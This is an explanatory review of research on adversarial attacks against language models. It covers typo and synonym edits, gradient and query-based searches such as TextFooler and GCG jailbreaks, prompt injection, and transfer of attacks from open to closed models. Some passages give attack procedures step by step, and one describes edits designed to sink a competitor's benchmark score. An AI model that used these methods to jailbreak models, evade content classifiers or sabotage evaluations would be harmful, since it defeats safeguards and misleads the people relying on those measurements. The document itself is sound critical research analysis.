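The altered embeddings don't correspond to any words, so nobody could type them into a chat window. They also can't transfer directly to another model, since each model has its own embedding space. Only people who run a model themselves can use this attack. But the result also suggests that a token search may fail because tokens are hard to search through, rather than because the network is robust.

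Embedding attacks are less informative about wrong answers to ordinary questions. Schwinn and colleagues set no limit on how far the embeddings could move, and no human reader can say what an arbitrary list of numbers means. So no one can check that the original answer is still correct, as the definition of an adversarial example requires.

### How a typo changes what the model reads

Small edits do harm partly because of how models split text into tokens. A common word such as "revolution" may be a single token, whose meaning the model has learned from a great many sentences. The same letters can also be split into "re", "v", "ol" and "ution", a sequence the model rarely sees in training. A misspelled word usually isn't in the vocabulary, so the tokeniser builds it from fragments like these, and the model has to infer the meaning from the pieces.

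In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect by changing how text was split into tokens without changing any letters. They fine-tuned a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters to answer questions about the letters in words. It answered 94.0% correctly with the usual splits, about 64% with random splits, and 6.1% with the most harmful splits they could find.

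Questions about spelling probably exaggerate the effect, because the splits determine which letters share a token. Random splits lowered the scores of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters by 1.9 to 7.4 points on six ordinary benchmarks, which cover subjects such as science and common sense. Varying the splits during training reduces the damage. Users of a closed model normally can't run this attack, because they send text and the provider's tokeniser splits it.

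Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a news classifier that built each word's embedding from single characters, so unfamiliar fragments aren't the whole explanation. One wrong character often moved a word's embedding close to those of unrelated words. When "local" became "loral", the nearest words were "moral" and "coral". The nearest words to "pas!t" were "pasturing", "pasture" and "pastor" instead of "past".

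Models can also repair some of this damage. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) identified the neurons and attention heads that are most active when a text contains typos. Attention heads are the components that bring in information from other positions in the text. Their results suggest that the early and late layers fix typos using the nearby text, while the middle layers do the main part of the repair using the wider context. The same neurons and heads also help the model understand ordinary text, so a developer couldn't simply strengthen them as if they were a separate spellchecker.

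### How the disturbance spreads

Each layer of a language model works on the output of the layer before it, and attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. An error that the early layers don't correct can therefore affect how the model processes unaltered words. Chan and colleagues studied this in four versions of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models, using 300 Wikipedia passages. They measured the models' outputs, the internal states after each layer and the behaviour of individual attention heads. The table gives the average loss per token for the smallest GPT-2, which was 3.92 on unaltered text.

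| Change to the text | Loss at a 5% rate | Loss at a 30% rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 6.10 | 7.21 |
| Keyboard typos | 5.91 | 7.19 |
| Random tokens | 4.81 | 8.57 |
| Random words | 4.67 | 7.38 |
| Shuffled tokens | 4.37 | 6.02 |
| Synonyms | 4.21 | 5.43 |

At the lower rate, typos appear to do more harm than replacing tokens with random ones, but the typo rate is per character and the replacement rate is per token. If each character has a 5% chance of changing, a five-letter word has a 23% chance of containing at least one error, so typos at this rate damage far more than 5% of the words. The passages also came without questions, so these figures don't measure wrong answers. A higher loss means that the model predicted the text less well, and even a good model should predict random words poorly.

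In GPT-2, typos and random characters produced internal states least similar to those for the original text, while shuffling produced fairly similar ones. Some of the difference is an artefact, because a typo can change the number of tokens, so that the tenth token of the altered text no longer corresponds to the tenth token of the original. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their similarity scores for typos reflect both this misalignment and real changes in the internal states.

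The comparison between HotFlip and random tokens avoids this problem. Chan and colleagues made a second version of each text, with random tokens in the positions where HotFlip had replaced tokens. At the 30% rate, HotFlip raised GPT-2's loss to 11.0, compared with 8.5 for the random tokens. This is slightly worse than the loss of about 10.8 for a model that gives every token in GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 the same probability. HotFlip also produced a higher loss than random tokens on all six models at both rates, and it changed GPT-2's internal states more. Since the positions and the number of edits were the same, the extra damage must have come from the choice of tokens.

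To find the components involved, Chan and colleagues ran GPT-2 on the altered text and replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its output on the original. The loss recovered most when they restored heads that tend to copy tokens from earlier in the text. For random tokens, the correlation between a head's copying score and the recovery was 0.74. Edits may do harm by disrupting copying, but the pattern could also arise if these heads have a large influence on the output in general. Chan and colleagues describe their findings as corroborating evidence of disruption, not "proof of a unique underlying mechanism". Their largest models have only about 1.5 billion parameters, so the details may not hold for current chatbots.

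### Are larger models harder to break?

Experiments on families of open-weight models can show what size does on its own, which comparisons between open and closed models can't easily do.

An early experiment gave mixed results on whether larger models resist attack better. In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used gradients to choose synonym swaps against T5, OPT and Llama models on five classification tasks. On IMDB film reviews, the attack success rate against OPT fell from 23% for the 125-million-parameter model to 15% for the 13-billion-parameter model. On shorter review snippets, it was 16% for the smallest OPT model, 10% for the one with 6.7 billion parameters and 19% for the largest. Going from 7 to 13 billion parameters made little difference to Llama.

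Some of the swaps also changed the meaning. In one task, the model had to say whether two sentences about roadworks meant the same thing. The attack replaced "culvert" with "drains" in the first sentence and "septic" in the second, so the right answer may well have been no. Some of the recorded successes are probably not adversarial examples, so small differences between model sizes mean little here.

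Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, ran a larger and better controlled study. They fine-tuned Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion, as classifiers. They then used GCG to find ten tokens that would flip the model's answer when added to the end of the text. In two of the six tasks, adding tokens to the end can't change the right answer, and they checked samples by hand for the other four. Fine-tuning made the small models nearly as accurate as the large ones on most tasks, and the attack success rate counted only examples the model had first got right. Differences in skill therefore explain less of the result than in most comparisons of models.

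Larger models were harder to fool on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On a task that asked which of two words was longer, size made no clear difference.

Attack success rose smoothly as Howe and colleagues used more computation, and larger models always took more computation to attack. Much of this increase is unavoidable because each query to a larger model takes more computation. Attacks on larger Pythia models also needed more rounds of search, but attacks on Qwen2.5 models needed about the same number regardless of model size.

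Howe and colleagues also tested how size interacts with adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked examples. Five rounds of it cut the attack's success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds than smaller ones to become equally robust, but more computation overall. At every size studied, the attacker could offset a doubling of the defender's computation with less than a doubling of their own. That advantage shrank as the models grew, and the researchers suggest that it could eventually pass to the defender. This extrapolates from classifiers with at most about 12 billion parameters and assumes that the attacker keeps using a similar attack. When the researchers moved the added tokens from the end of the text to the beginning, the training did not reliably protect any of the models.

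*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) also found that model size affects how much computation a jailbreak needs more than it affects whether the jailbreak eventually works, although gradient search did become less successful on larger models. The study measured the computation an attacker needs to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests. It compared GCG with an attack that needs little computation because it puts each request into ready-made templates, and it used another LLM to judge the replies. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 chat models, with computation in trillions of operations per request and success rates after ten steps.

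| Model | Gradient search, computation | Gradient search, success | Templates, computation | Templates, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 99% | 8.2 | 99% |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 81% | 13.4 | 98% |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 73% | 22.8 | 94% |

The largest model took about 20 times as much computation to break by gradient search as the smallest. Most of that increase comes from its size, because it has about 15 times as many parameters and the computation needed to run a model grows roughly in proportion to its parameters. The drop in success from 99% to 73% suggests some added resistance to the attack, but ten steps is a short search. Howe and colleagues ran up to 128 steps in some experiments, and success kept rising.

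The attacks also take little compute in absolute terms. Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked 200 requests in three to ten hours on a single graphics card, or one to three minutes each. An attacker who wanted to avoid even this much compute could use templates, which worked almost as well on the largest model as on the smallest.

Training made at least as much difference as size. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested four versions of Tulu 3 from successive stages of its training, each with 8 billion parameters. Gradient search succeeded every time against the base model, but only 31% of the time after the first stage, in which the model learned from example replies. After two more stages, the rate rose to 54%.

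### What output-only tests can miss

Ehghaghi and colleagues also compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had received extra safety training. When another LLM repeatedly rewrote the requests, using only the model's replies as a guide, the extra training cut the success rate from 98% to 75%. But it raised the success rate of gradient search, from 36% to 67%. A tester who saw only the replies would have concluded that the training had made the model more robust, and would have missed the new weakness that a tester with the weights would have found. Ehghaghi and colleagues think this happened because the training used attacks written in ordinary language, whereas gradient search produces strings that no person would write.

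A closed model could have the same kind of weakness, and outsiders would have no direct way to find it. Its developer could run a gradient search internally, but anyone else has to rely on the developer's account of the results. A failed search would not prove that the weakness is absent, because a longer or better search might find it.

The robustness gap between open and closed models is hard to measure. If a gradient search breaks an open model and a weaker attack fails on a closed one, the difference may be due to the attacks rather than the models. To learn about closed models, Ehghaghi and colleagues had to use another open-weight model as a stand-in and test it with examples they had made on other models.

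## Experiments that only query a model

A tester without access to a model's weights can search for harmful edits by trying a change and using the model's answer to choose the next one. This works on both open and closed models, so the same attack can adapt to each. The search takes many more queries than one guided by gradients, and its success depends on how much information each reply contains.

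### Searching with a confidence score

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, set out the method that most later attacks build on, TextFooler. It needs the confidence that a classifier assigns to each label as well as the label itself. The attack works like this:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the confidence in the correct label falls. That fall is the word's importance.
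2. Take the most important word, ignoring function words such as "the", and list up to 50 near-synonyms.
3. Discard any candidate that is a different part of speech, or that changes the sentence too much according to an automatic similarity score.
4. Try the remaining candidates on the model. If any of them flips the answer, keep the one closest in meaning to the original and stop.
5. If none does, keep the candidate that most lowers the correct label's score, and move on to the next word.

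Suppose a classifier is 95% confident that a review is positive. Removing the word "wonderful" lowers its confidence to 55%, while removing "film" lowers it only to 94%. The importance of "wonderful" is 0.95 − 0.55 = 0.40 and that of "film" is 0.01, so the attack starts with "wonderful".

For a 20-word text, the ranking takes 20 queries and trying 50 candidates at each of five positions takes another 250, for a total of 270. The real number is usually lower because the filters in step 3 remove some candidates and the search stops as soon as the model's answer changes. Jin and colleagues attacked BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, after fine-tuning it for each task. They needed an average of 166 queries for 20-word snippets of film reviews and 4,403 for news articles of about 885 words. On the snippets, the attack changed about one word in six and reduced BERT's accuracy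 from 86.0% to 11.5%.

TextFooler takes its synonyms from a fixed list of word vectors, which ignores the rest of the sentence. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) instead uses BERT, which was trained to fill in missing words and so can suggest words that fit the context. It ranks words by importance by masking them instead of deleting them, but leaves the original word visible when generating replacements, because BERT, given only "I like the ___", would be as likely to suggest "dog" as "cat".

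BERT doesn't distinguish synonyms from antonyms, since both can fill the same gap in a sentence. Li and colleagues therefore used a dictionary to remove antonyms when they attacked sentiment classifiers. They also compared their attack with TextFooler and GeneticAttack, which breeds altered texts over many generations. These are the results on Yelp reviews, which a fine-tuned BERT classified with 95.6% accuracy before the attacks.

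| Attack | Accuracy after the attack | Words changed | Queries per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeneticAttack | 31.0% | 10.1% | 6,137 |
| TextFooler | 6.6% | 12.8% | 743 |
| BERT-Attack | 5.1% | 4.1% | 273 |

The same classifier looks far more robust against GeneticAttack than against BERT-Attack, even though GeneticAttack used more than 20 times as many queries.

### Signals that a provider can withdraw

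An LLM's nearest equivalent to a confidence score is its next-token probabilities. If the model has to answer "positive" or "negative", a search like TextFooler's can use the probabilities of those two words as a guide. The provider of a closed model may withhold these probabilities.

Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) report in *Fun-tuning* that some interfaces returned the probability of every token, OpenAI's returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely, and others returned none. Twenty would probably be enough to attack a model choosing between two labels, since both labels should usually be among them. They are much less useful for forcing a particular long reply, because its first words may not be on the list.

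Providers have also restricted these signals after researchers showed how to exploit them. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, which is about copying models rather than fooling them, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered some of the parameters of closed models through their interfaces, partly from token probabilities. OpenAI and Google changed those interfaces in response. Labunets and colleagues found that the loss a provider reports during fine-tuning could help attackers design prompt injections, and Google limited its fine-tuning interface in early April 2025. Changes like these can make an experiment on a closed model impossible to repeat.

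### When only the label comes back

Importance ranking doesn't work without confidence scores. In the earlier example, the classifier returns "positive" whether "wonderful" or "film" is missing, so the tester can't tell which word matters more. Hard-label attacks, which use only the predicted label, therefore usually start by making random synonym swaps until the label flips. They then use the remaining queries to bring the text closer to the original while keeping the label wrong.

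Earlier hard-label methods mostly made these repairs one position at a time and didn't revisit them, so an early choice could rule out a better combination. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, instead return to the changed positions at random and try other synonyms. They give each candidate x′ a rating

π(x′) = A(x′) · Q(x′, x)

where x is the original text. A is higher if changes at the same position have often gone with a flipped answer earlier in the search, so it partly replaces the missing importance score. Q measures quality, and half its weight goes to keeping the number of changed words low. The rest goes to similarity of meaning, grammar and fluency.

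The chance of accepting a candidate depends partly on how its rating compares with that of the current text. The search may still accept a somewhat worse candidate, which helps it escape dead ends. The attacker computes the ratings locally and queries the model only about accepted candidates, so rejected ones use no queries. The table compares this method, LBA, with TextFooler on film-review snippets, again with a fine-tuned BERT as the target.

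| Queries allowed | TextFooler (sees scores), success | LBA (sees labels only), success | TextFooler, words changed | LBA, words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14% | 91% | 11.4% | 14.0% |
| 100 | 52% | 94% | 13.9% | 12.4% |
| 150 | 73% | 95% | 14.9% | 12.1% |

The attack with less information succeeds more often because its random swaps flip the answer quickly. TextFooler uses about 20 of its first 50 queries to rank words, and the remaining 30 may not be enough to try every candidate for even one word. But random swaps damage the text. With 50 queries, the older hard-label methods changed between 22% and 31% of the words. All the hard-label attacks in this comparison started from the same kind of random swaps and had the same success rate, so LBA improved only the quality of the text.

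Even LBA's texts often lost their original meaning. Guo and colleagues asked ten volunteers to label altered snippets made with 100 queries, and on average they chose the original label only 70.4% of the time. If that figure holds for all the successes, the share of snippets with a genuine adversarial example is closer to two-thirds than to 94%. People misread some unaltered reviews too, so the true share may be slightly higher than this estimate. On longer film reviews, where a few swaps matter less, the volunteers chose the original label 90.6% of the time.

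### Raising a paper's marks

Some tasks give the attacker a score as part of the answer. In the peer-review study by Lin and colleagues, LLMs scored machine-learning papers from 1 to 10 on eight aspects, such as originality and clarity, and the attacker tried to raise the total score. The targets were two closed models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and two open-weight models, Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral-Small-3.1.

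Because a whole paper is too long to search word by word, Lin and colleagues edited only the passages whose wording reappeared in the model's review of the unaltered paper. They used TextFooler, BERT-Attack, two attacks that add typos or stray punctuation, and one that rewrites sentences in the style of the Bible. The table averages the results of the five attacks on 523 papers.

| Model | Total rose by at least 1 point | Average rise (points) |
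|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (closed) | 87% | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o (closed) | 90% | 4.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79% | 2.7 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 90% | 3.8 |

The closed models were no more robust than the open ones, and the most resistant of the four was an open model. However, chance could explain much of the result. The models ran at a temperature of 0.3, which allows some randomness, so the same paper can get different marks on different runs. Each attack made between 25 and 69 queries per paper on average and kept the version with the highest total. If marking an unaltered paper again had a 5% chance of raising its total by a point or more, the chance of at least one such rise in 50 attempts would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

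The attacks also had similar success rates against GPT-4o-mini despite making very different edits, which suggests that chance played a part. The punctuation attack changed less than 1% of the characters in the sentences it edited and had a success rate of 85%, while the biblical rewriting replaced most of the wording and had a success rate of 89%. Lin and colleagues found that the rises in marks were statistically significant, but their test compared the marks before and after the attack and didn't allow for picking the best of many attempts. Marking each unaltered paper as many times as its altered versions and keeping the highest total would separate the effect of the edits from luck.

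Some edits also changed what the papers claimed. In one example, BERT-Attack changed "implicit relation discovery" to "explicit relation discovery", another case of the antonym problem. In the same sentence, TextFooler changed "the model" to "the paragon", which is unnatural in a paper.

### Perturbations written by language models

TextFooler and BERT-Attack choose from lists of substitute words, whereas an LLM can also choose what kind of edit to make. *Exploring the Adversarial Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2024) tested this by giving three open-weight models a short definition of adversarial examples and prompting them to alter 643 hateful tweets so that a classifier would no longer flag them. After each attempt, the model received its previous versions of the tweet and the classifier's score for each. The target was a small BERT classifier,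 not another LLM.

With no limit on the size of the edits, Mistral-7B succeeded on 75% of the tweets, Mixtral-8x7B on 91% and OpenChat 3.5 on 97%. Successful attacks took four to seven updates on average. When the researchers allowed at most ten character changes per step, the rates fell to 70%, 77% and 45%. OpenChat's rate fell the most because it had been making much larger edits, sometimes replacing whole sentences and reversing their meaning. GPT-4 and Llama 2 refused the task, though the researchers expected them to be similarly capable without their safety training.

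In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) used LLMs to attack other LLMs, relying only on the labels the target returned. They tested GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B on detecting spam, hateful or offensive speech, toxic comments and fake news, using 100 examples from each of four datasets and 300 from a second spam dataset. They attacked only the examples the target had classified correctly.

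The main method, Dynamic Deceptor, uses one LLM in four roles, with a different prompt for each. The LLM suggests why the target gave its answer, turns that explanation into instructions for rewriting the text, rewrites the text, and rates how close the result is to the original, from 1 to 10. If the target still answers correctly or the rating is too low, the process repeats, for up to eight rounds. Static Deceptor, a version that needs less computation, leaves out the explanation and the tailored instructions.

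Dynamic Deceptor succeeded on 82% of examples against Llama and 67% against GPT-4o, averaged over the five datasets. Static Deceptor averaged 80% and 60%. An older attack, in which an LLM follows fixed instructions to add typos, swap synonyms and paraphrase, succeeded on at most about 1% of examples from any dataset, for either model.

These success rates are hard to trust because many of the rewritten texts should have received a different label. In one published example, the rewriting model had instructions to remove any hateful or offensive language from a tweet. It replaced an insult with "this person", and the target then classified the tweet as inoffensive, which seems correct. In the fake-news task, a false claim that a congressman "is responsible for" a government loan guarantee became a claim that he "supported" it, which might be true. Sultana and colleagues acknowledge that their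 rewritten comments were less aggressive and that their rewritten spam often lacked the original links and phone numbers.

They checked meaning with an LLM because the usual comparison of sentence vectors is unreliable. It gave a similarity of 0.82 to two sentences that described a project as "a complete success" and "a complete failure", while GPT-4o rated the same pair 1 out of 10. But GPT-4o also gave its own rewrites of hate speech an average of 8.6. An LLM judge can detect that two texts cover the same subject and still miss that the rewrite has lost the one feature that determines the label. The insult example suggests that most of the successes behind the 97% rate against GPT-4o on hateful tweets are such cases.

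### A sturdier model or a poorer search?

Dynamic Deceptor's success rate was 15 points lower on GPT-4o than on Llama-3-70B. Each model was attacking itself, so the gap could come from the closed model being more robust, from the change of attacker, or from both. Sultana and colleagues also ran GPT-4o as the attacker against Llama, which makes it possible to separate the effects of attacker and target.

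| Dataset | Llama attacks Llama | GPT-4o attacks GPT-4o | GPT-4o attacks Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 64% | 52% | 53% |
| Other spam | 61% | 47% | 48% |
| Hateful or offensive speech | 99% | 97% | 93% |
| Toxic comments | 86% | 75% | 53% |
| Fake news | 100% | 65% | 61% |
| Average | 82% | 67% | 62% |

When GPT-4o is the attacker in both cases, the gap disappears. The closed model did five points worse, but that difference is too small to mean much, because two sets of results for what appears to be the same GPT-4o test differ by six points on both toxic comments and fake news. GPT-4o may also have had an advantage in explaining its own answers.

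The attacking model also judged similarity, and Llama judged leniently, giving high ratings to some rewrites that kept only fragments of the original. Part of its success therefore probably came from accepting texts that GPT-4o would have rejected. Raising Llama's pass mark from 5 to 7 only lowered its average success on four of the datasets from 87% to 79%. The experiments did not include Llama attacking GPT-4o with GPT-4o as the judge throughout. That test would show how much of the difference comes from the rewriting and how much from the judging.

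Guo and colleagues used the same search against every model and found a closed model harder to fool. With 50 queries per film-review snippet, the hard-label attacks succeeded on roughly 90% of snippets against Llama 2, 97% against Vicuna and 72% against a closed OpenAI model. LBA also had to change more words to fool the closed model, about 20% compared with 15% for Llama 2 and 11% for Vicuna. This is better evidence that the closed model is more robust, but both open models have only 7 billion parameters and date from 2023, so the difference may be due to the closed model being more capable. Which closed model they tested is also unclear. They call it GPT-4o, but the full name they give belongs to a text-to-speech version of GPT-4o-mini.

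The difference was much larger for prompt injection. Sultana and colleagues inserted instructions telling the model what to answer, which worked on an average of 70% of examples for Llama and 2% for GPT-4o. They didn't search for instructions suited to either model, so a poorer search can't explain the difference. The researchers credit OpenAI's training of GPT-4o to put the provider's instructions above the user's, which is plausible but untested. That training also wouldn't obviously help GPT-4o with a reworded spam message, which contains no instructions to ignore.

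A low attack success rate on a closed model is therefore weak evidence that the model resists attacks meant to cause wrong answers on ordinary tasks. GPT-4o withstood nearly every attack that used fixed instructions, but it failed on about half or more of the spam messages under Dynamic Deceptor. The problem is worse because every query to a closed model costs money. Dynamic Deceptor cost about seven cents per text on GPT-4o, and Sultana and colleagues limited their samples partly because of the cost. Lin and colleagues restricted their word-level searches to the 50 most important words and at most 15 replacements for each.

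Testers can check whether a search is poor by allowing it more queries. TextFooler's success rate against BERT rose from 14% to 73% as the limit went from 50 queries to 150, so the 14% mostly reflected the limit. If a closed model's failure rate is still rising when the testers run out of money, they still don't know how vulnerable the model is. A rate that levels off is more informative, but only about that kind of search.

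## Experiments that carry examples from open models to closed ones

A tester can avoid most queries to a closed model by searching for harmful edits on an open-weight model and then trying the results on the closed one. Researchers call the open-weight model the surrogate and say that an example transfers if it also fools the closed one. The search can use the surrogate's gradients and query it as often as necessary, and each finished example then needs only one query to the closed model.

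A careful version of the experiment has four steps:

1. Choose questions that both models answer correctly.
2. Alter each question until the surrogate gets it wrong, using any of the searches described so far.
3. Discard the altered questions whose correct answer has changed, and keep the rest.
4. Give those to the target and count its wrong answers.

The same result can give very different success rates depending on the denominator. If the search fools the surrogate on 40 of 100 questions, and 10 of those 40 also fool the target, the transfer rate is 25%, but the attack succeeds against the target on 10% of all questions.

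Researchers have known since at least 2019 that adversarial text can transfer between language models. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) describes short token strings that cause errors when added to any input from a dataset. The search used one model's gradients, but the strings also worked on other models for every dataset in the study.

### Why an example can fool two models

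Suppose an edit is a step in a plane, and each model's loss rises fastest along its gradient, which is (1, 0) for the surrogate and (0.6, 0.8) for the target. A step of length 1 along the surrogate's gradient raises the surrogate's loss by 1 and the target's by 0.6. If the target's gradient were (0, 1), the same step wouldn't change the target's loss, although a step of the same length along the target's own gradient would still raise it by 1. How well an example transfers therefore depends on how similar the two models are, as well as on how fragile the target is.

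Research on images offers some reasons why models might be similar in this way. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) reviews several, including similar gradients and the tendency of different models to learn the same "non-robust features". These are patterns that help a model predict the right answer but that a small change to the input can reverse. Language models train on overlapping collections of web text, so they could well learn the same non-robust features, although this is hard to check when the training data is private.

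Ball and colleagues studied jailbreak transfer in four open-weight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. For each model, they used GCG to generate 100 strings to add to each of 100 disallowed requests, then tried the strings on other requests and other models. They also measured a "refusal direction" inside each model, which is the difference between its average internal states on harmful and harmless requests. Strings that pushed the internal state further from refusal transferred more often, and requests that activated the refusal direction less before a string was added were easier to jailbreak. Shifts in other directions mattered less, and their effect varied between models. Within the same model, similarity in meaning between two requests explained at most 5% of the variance in whether a string transferred from one to the other.

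Strings made on Llama 3.2, the more resistant model, also worked better on Qwen2.5 than Qwen2.5's did on Llama 3.2. None of the four models was closed, but if this pattern holds more widely, testers will find it harder to carry examples from a weak open model to a well-defended closed one than the other way around. The refusal direction can't explain much about wrong answers to exam questions, since those don't involve refusing.

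### Irrelevant sentences in maths problems

The best-known recent transfer experiment on wrong answers is CatAttack, from *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* by Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025). They wanted to fool reasoning models, which are slow and expensive to attack directly because they write out long chains of steps before answering. They therefore used DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model without this extra reasoning, as the surrogate. GPT-4o added text before or after each maths problem, another model judged the surrogate's answer, and the process repeated up to 20 times.

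DeepSeek V3 correctly answered 1,618 of the original problems, and the search made it fail on altered versions of 574 of them, or 35%. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from the same family, failed on 114 of those 574 altered problems, a transfer rate of 20%. The reported rate for a smaller Qwen model trained on R1's outputs was 50%.

Many of the 114 failures weren't adversarial examples. When people checked them, only 60% of the altered problems still had their original meaning, and R1's answer was wrong in about 80% of those. If these shares hold for all 114, about 55 were genuine, which lowers the transfer rate from 20% to about 10%.

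Rajeev and colleagues then looked for additions that would work on any problem and chose three: general advice about saving money, the remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, and a question suggesting a wrong answer. Adding the advice about saving to a problem about a shop's monthly revenue produced the answer $4,625 instead of $4,000. They tested all three additions on 225 new problems. In the paper's original version, from March 2025, R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, and the smaller Qwen model's rose from about 2.8% to 8.0%.

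The tripling partly reflects how failures were counted, because the higher figures count a problem as failed if any of the three additions led to a wrong answer. If R1 has a 1.5% chance of error on each run, three independent runs on the unaltered problem would produce at least one error 1 − 0.985³ = 4.4% of the time, almost the same as the 4.5% in the experiment. The same calculation for the Qwen model gives 8.2%. The real chance figures are probably somewhat lower, since errors on the same problem are unlikely to be fully independent, but a fair comparison would also give the original problems three tries.

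The results for single additions avoid this problem. The suggestive question doubled R1's error rate and the advice about saving raised it by 70%, while the remark about cats made no difference. These effects may be real but are small in absolute terms, since 1.5% of 225 problems is only three or four.

An older experiment included the kind of control that CatAttack needed. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) reports that four meaningless phrases, made of words the model relied on too heavily, lowered a question-answering model's accuracy from 33.5% to 3.3% when their effects were combined. Phrases made of words that had little influence on the model lowered it only to 27.1%. Most of the damage therefore came from the choice of words, not from having several attempts or a longer question.

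DeepSeek V3 and R1 are both open-weight, so CatAttack's error rates measure transfer between open models. For OpenAI's closed o1 and o3-mini, the main results cover only response length, which matters because users pay for every token. The table shows how often the added text made a response longer than a given multiple of its original length.

| Model | Over 1.5 times | Over 2 times | Over 4 times |
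|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (closed) | 26.4% | 9.9% | 1.3% |
| o3-mini (closed) | 16.8% | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 28.0% | 16.2% | 4.8% |
| Qwen 32B, trained on R1's outputs | 42.2% | 32.5% | 15.3% |

The closed models were affected less often, but we would expect this even if all four models were equally easy to slow down, because the search used a DeepSeek model. Response length also varies from run to run, and some of these responses would have been much longer even without the added text.

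### Right answers with wrong explanations

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligning Reasoning with Answers*, did carry examples from open models to closed ones, but they were looking for a different failure. They asked models to answer first and explain afterwards, and searched for edits that would spoil the explanation while leaving the answer correct. Their method inserts random tokens into the question, adding about a fifth to its length, then uses gradients to replace some of them. The search tries to increase

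L = L_c − λL_a

where L_c measures how far the explanation has moved from the original one, L_a does the same for the answer, and λ adjusts for their different lengths. One LLM checks that the question still means the same, and another judges the explanation.

The attacks targeted five open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on one-step arithmetic (SingleEq), multi-step arithmetic (GSM8K) and common-sense questions (StrategyQA). The table averages the results over the five models and counts only questions the models had answered correctly before the attack.

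| Outcome on the surrogates | SingleEq | GSM8K | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, wrong explanation (the goal) | 6% | 12% | 14% |
| Wrong answer | 39% | 60% | 28% |
| Right answer, right explanation | 55% | 28% | 59% |

The edits caused wrong answers far more often than the failure the researchers wanted. But the researchers tested only the examples that caused that failure (the first row) on the closed models GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, so the experiment doesn't show how often the wrong answers would have transferred.

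Transfer varied by task and by surrogate. The common-sense examples transferred well to GPT-3.5-turbo but much less well to GPT-4o, the more capable model, while the GSM8K examples transferred more consistently to both. Examples made on Qwen2.5-7B did especially well against GPT-4o on the two arithmetic sets. Jiang and colleagues suggest that Qwen's examples match GPT-4o's decision boundaries closely, but Qwen's accuracy and success rate imply only about 9 successful examples on SingleEq and 13 on GSM8K.

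The judging adds more uncertainty, because the LLM that judged explanations agreed with people on 74% to 88% of a sample. When the success rate is only about 10%, many of the successes could be judging mistakes. On GSM8K, inserting random tokens into questions for Llama-3-8B, without any search, produced the intended failure 10.0% of the time, compared with 14.7% for the full method.

Some edits also damaged the question. In a problem about 48 doughnuts in 4 boxes, an inserted word split "48" into "4" and "8". The model still gave the right answer, 12, but it misread the numbers and its explanation was wrong. People who checked 50 altered questions from each set thought the meaning had changed substantially in 2% of the SingleEq questions, 6% of those from GSM8K and 12% of those from StrategyQA.

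### Edits that harm one model and spare the rest

Dubrovsky and colleagues instead looked for edits that don't transfer. Someone could use such edits to lower a competitor's score on a public benchmark without affecting the other models. The researchers tested three open-weight models of similar size on 285 MMLU questions, and edited the question or the instruction but not the answer options. They used two attacks, BAE, which uses BERT to suggest replacement words, and DeepWordBug, which adds typos.

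They first ran both attacks as usual, without trying to keep the edits from affecting the other models. The table shows how many points each model lost when the edits were made using that model and when they were made using each of the other two.

| Model | Word changes, made on itself | Word changes, made on the others | Typos, made on itself | Typos, made on the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 12 | 8 and 6 | 12 | 4 and 1 |
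| Qwen2-7B | 22 | 6 and 5 | 15 | 2 and 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 9 and 5 | 8 | 5 and 4 |

On average, the word changes did 61% less damage when moved to another model, and the typos did 77% less. All three models are open, so closed access can't explain this loss. Typos written to attack Mistral lowered Qwen's score by two points, while a direct attack on Qwen with the same method lowered it by 15. A tester who saw only the two-point drop and didn't know Qwen was open might have concluded that it was a robust closed model.

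Dubrovsky and colleagues then let the search accept an edit only if the target got the question wrong and the other two models got it right. Under this rule, word changes lowered Mistral's score by 13 points, while Qwen's didn't change and Llama's rose by 2. The examples were deliberately selected for this difference, but they show that a set of examples can harm one model badly and have no effect on another that is at least as vulnerable to an attack aimed at it.

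Edits can also fail to transfer between models from the same family, even though the models share a developer and presumably have similar training data. Word changes made on Llama-3.2-3B under the same rule lowered its score by 11 points but raised the 1-billion-parameter version's score by one. This may be partly because the smaller model started at 45%, closer to guessing, so its score had less room to fall.

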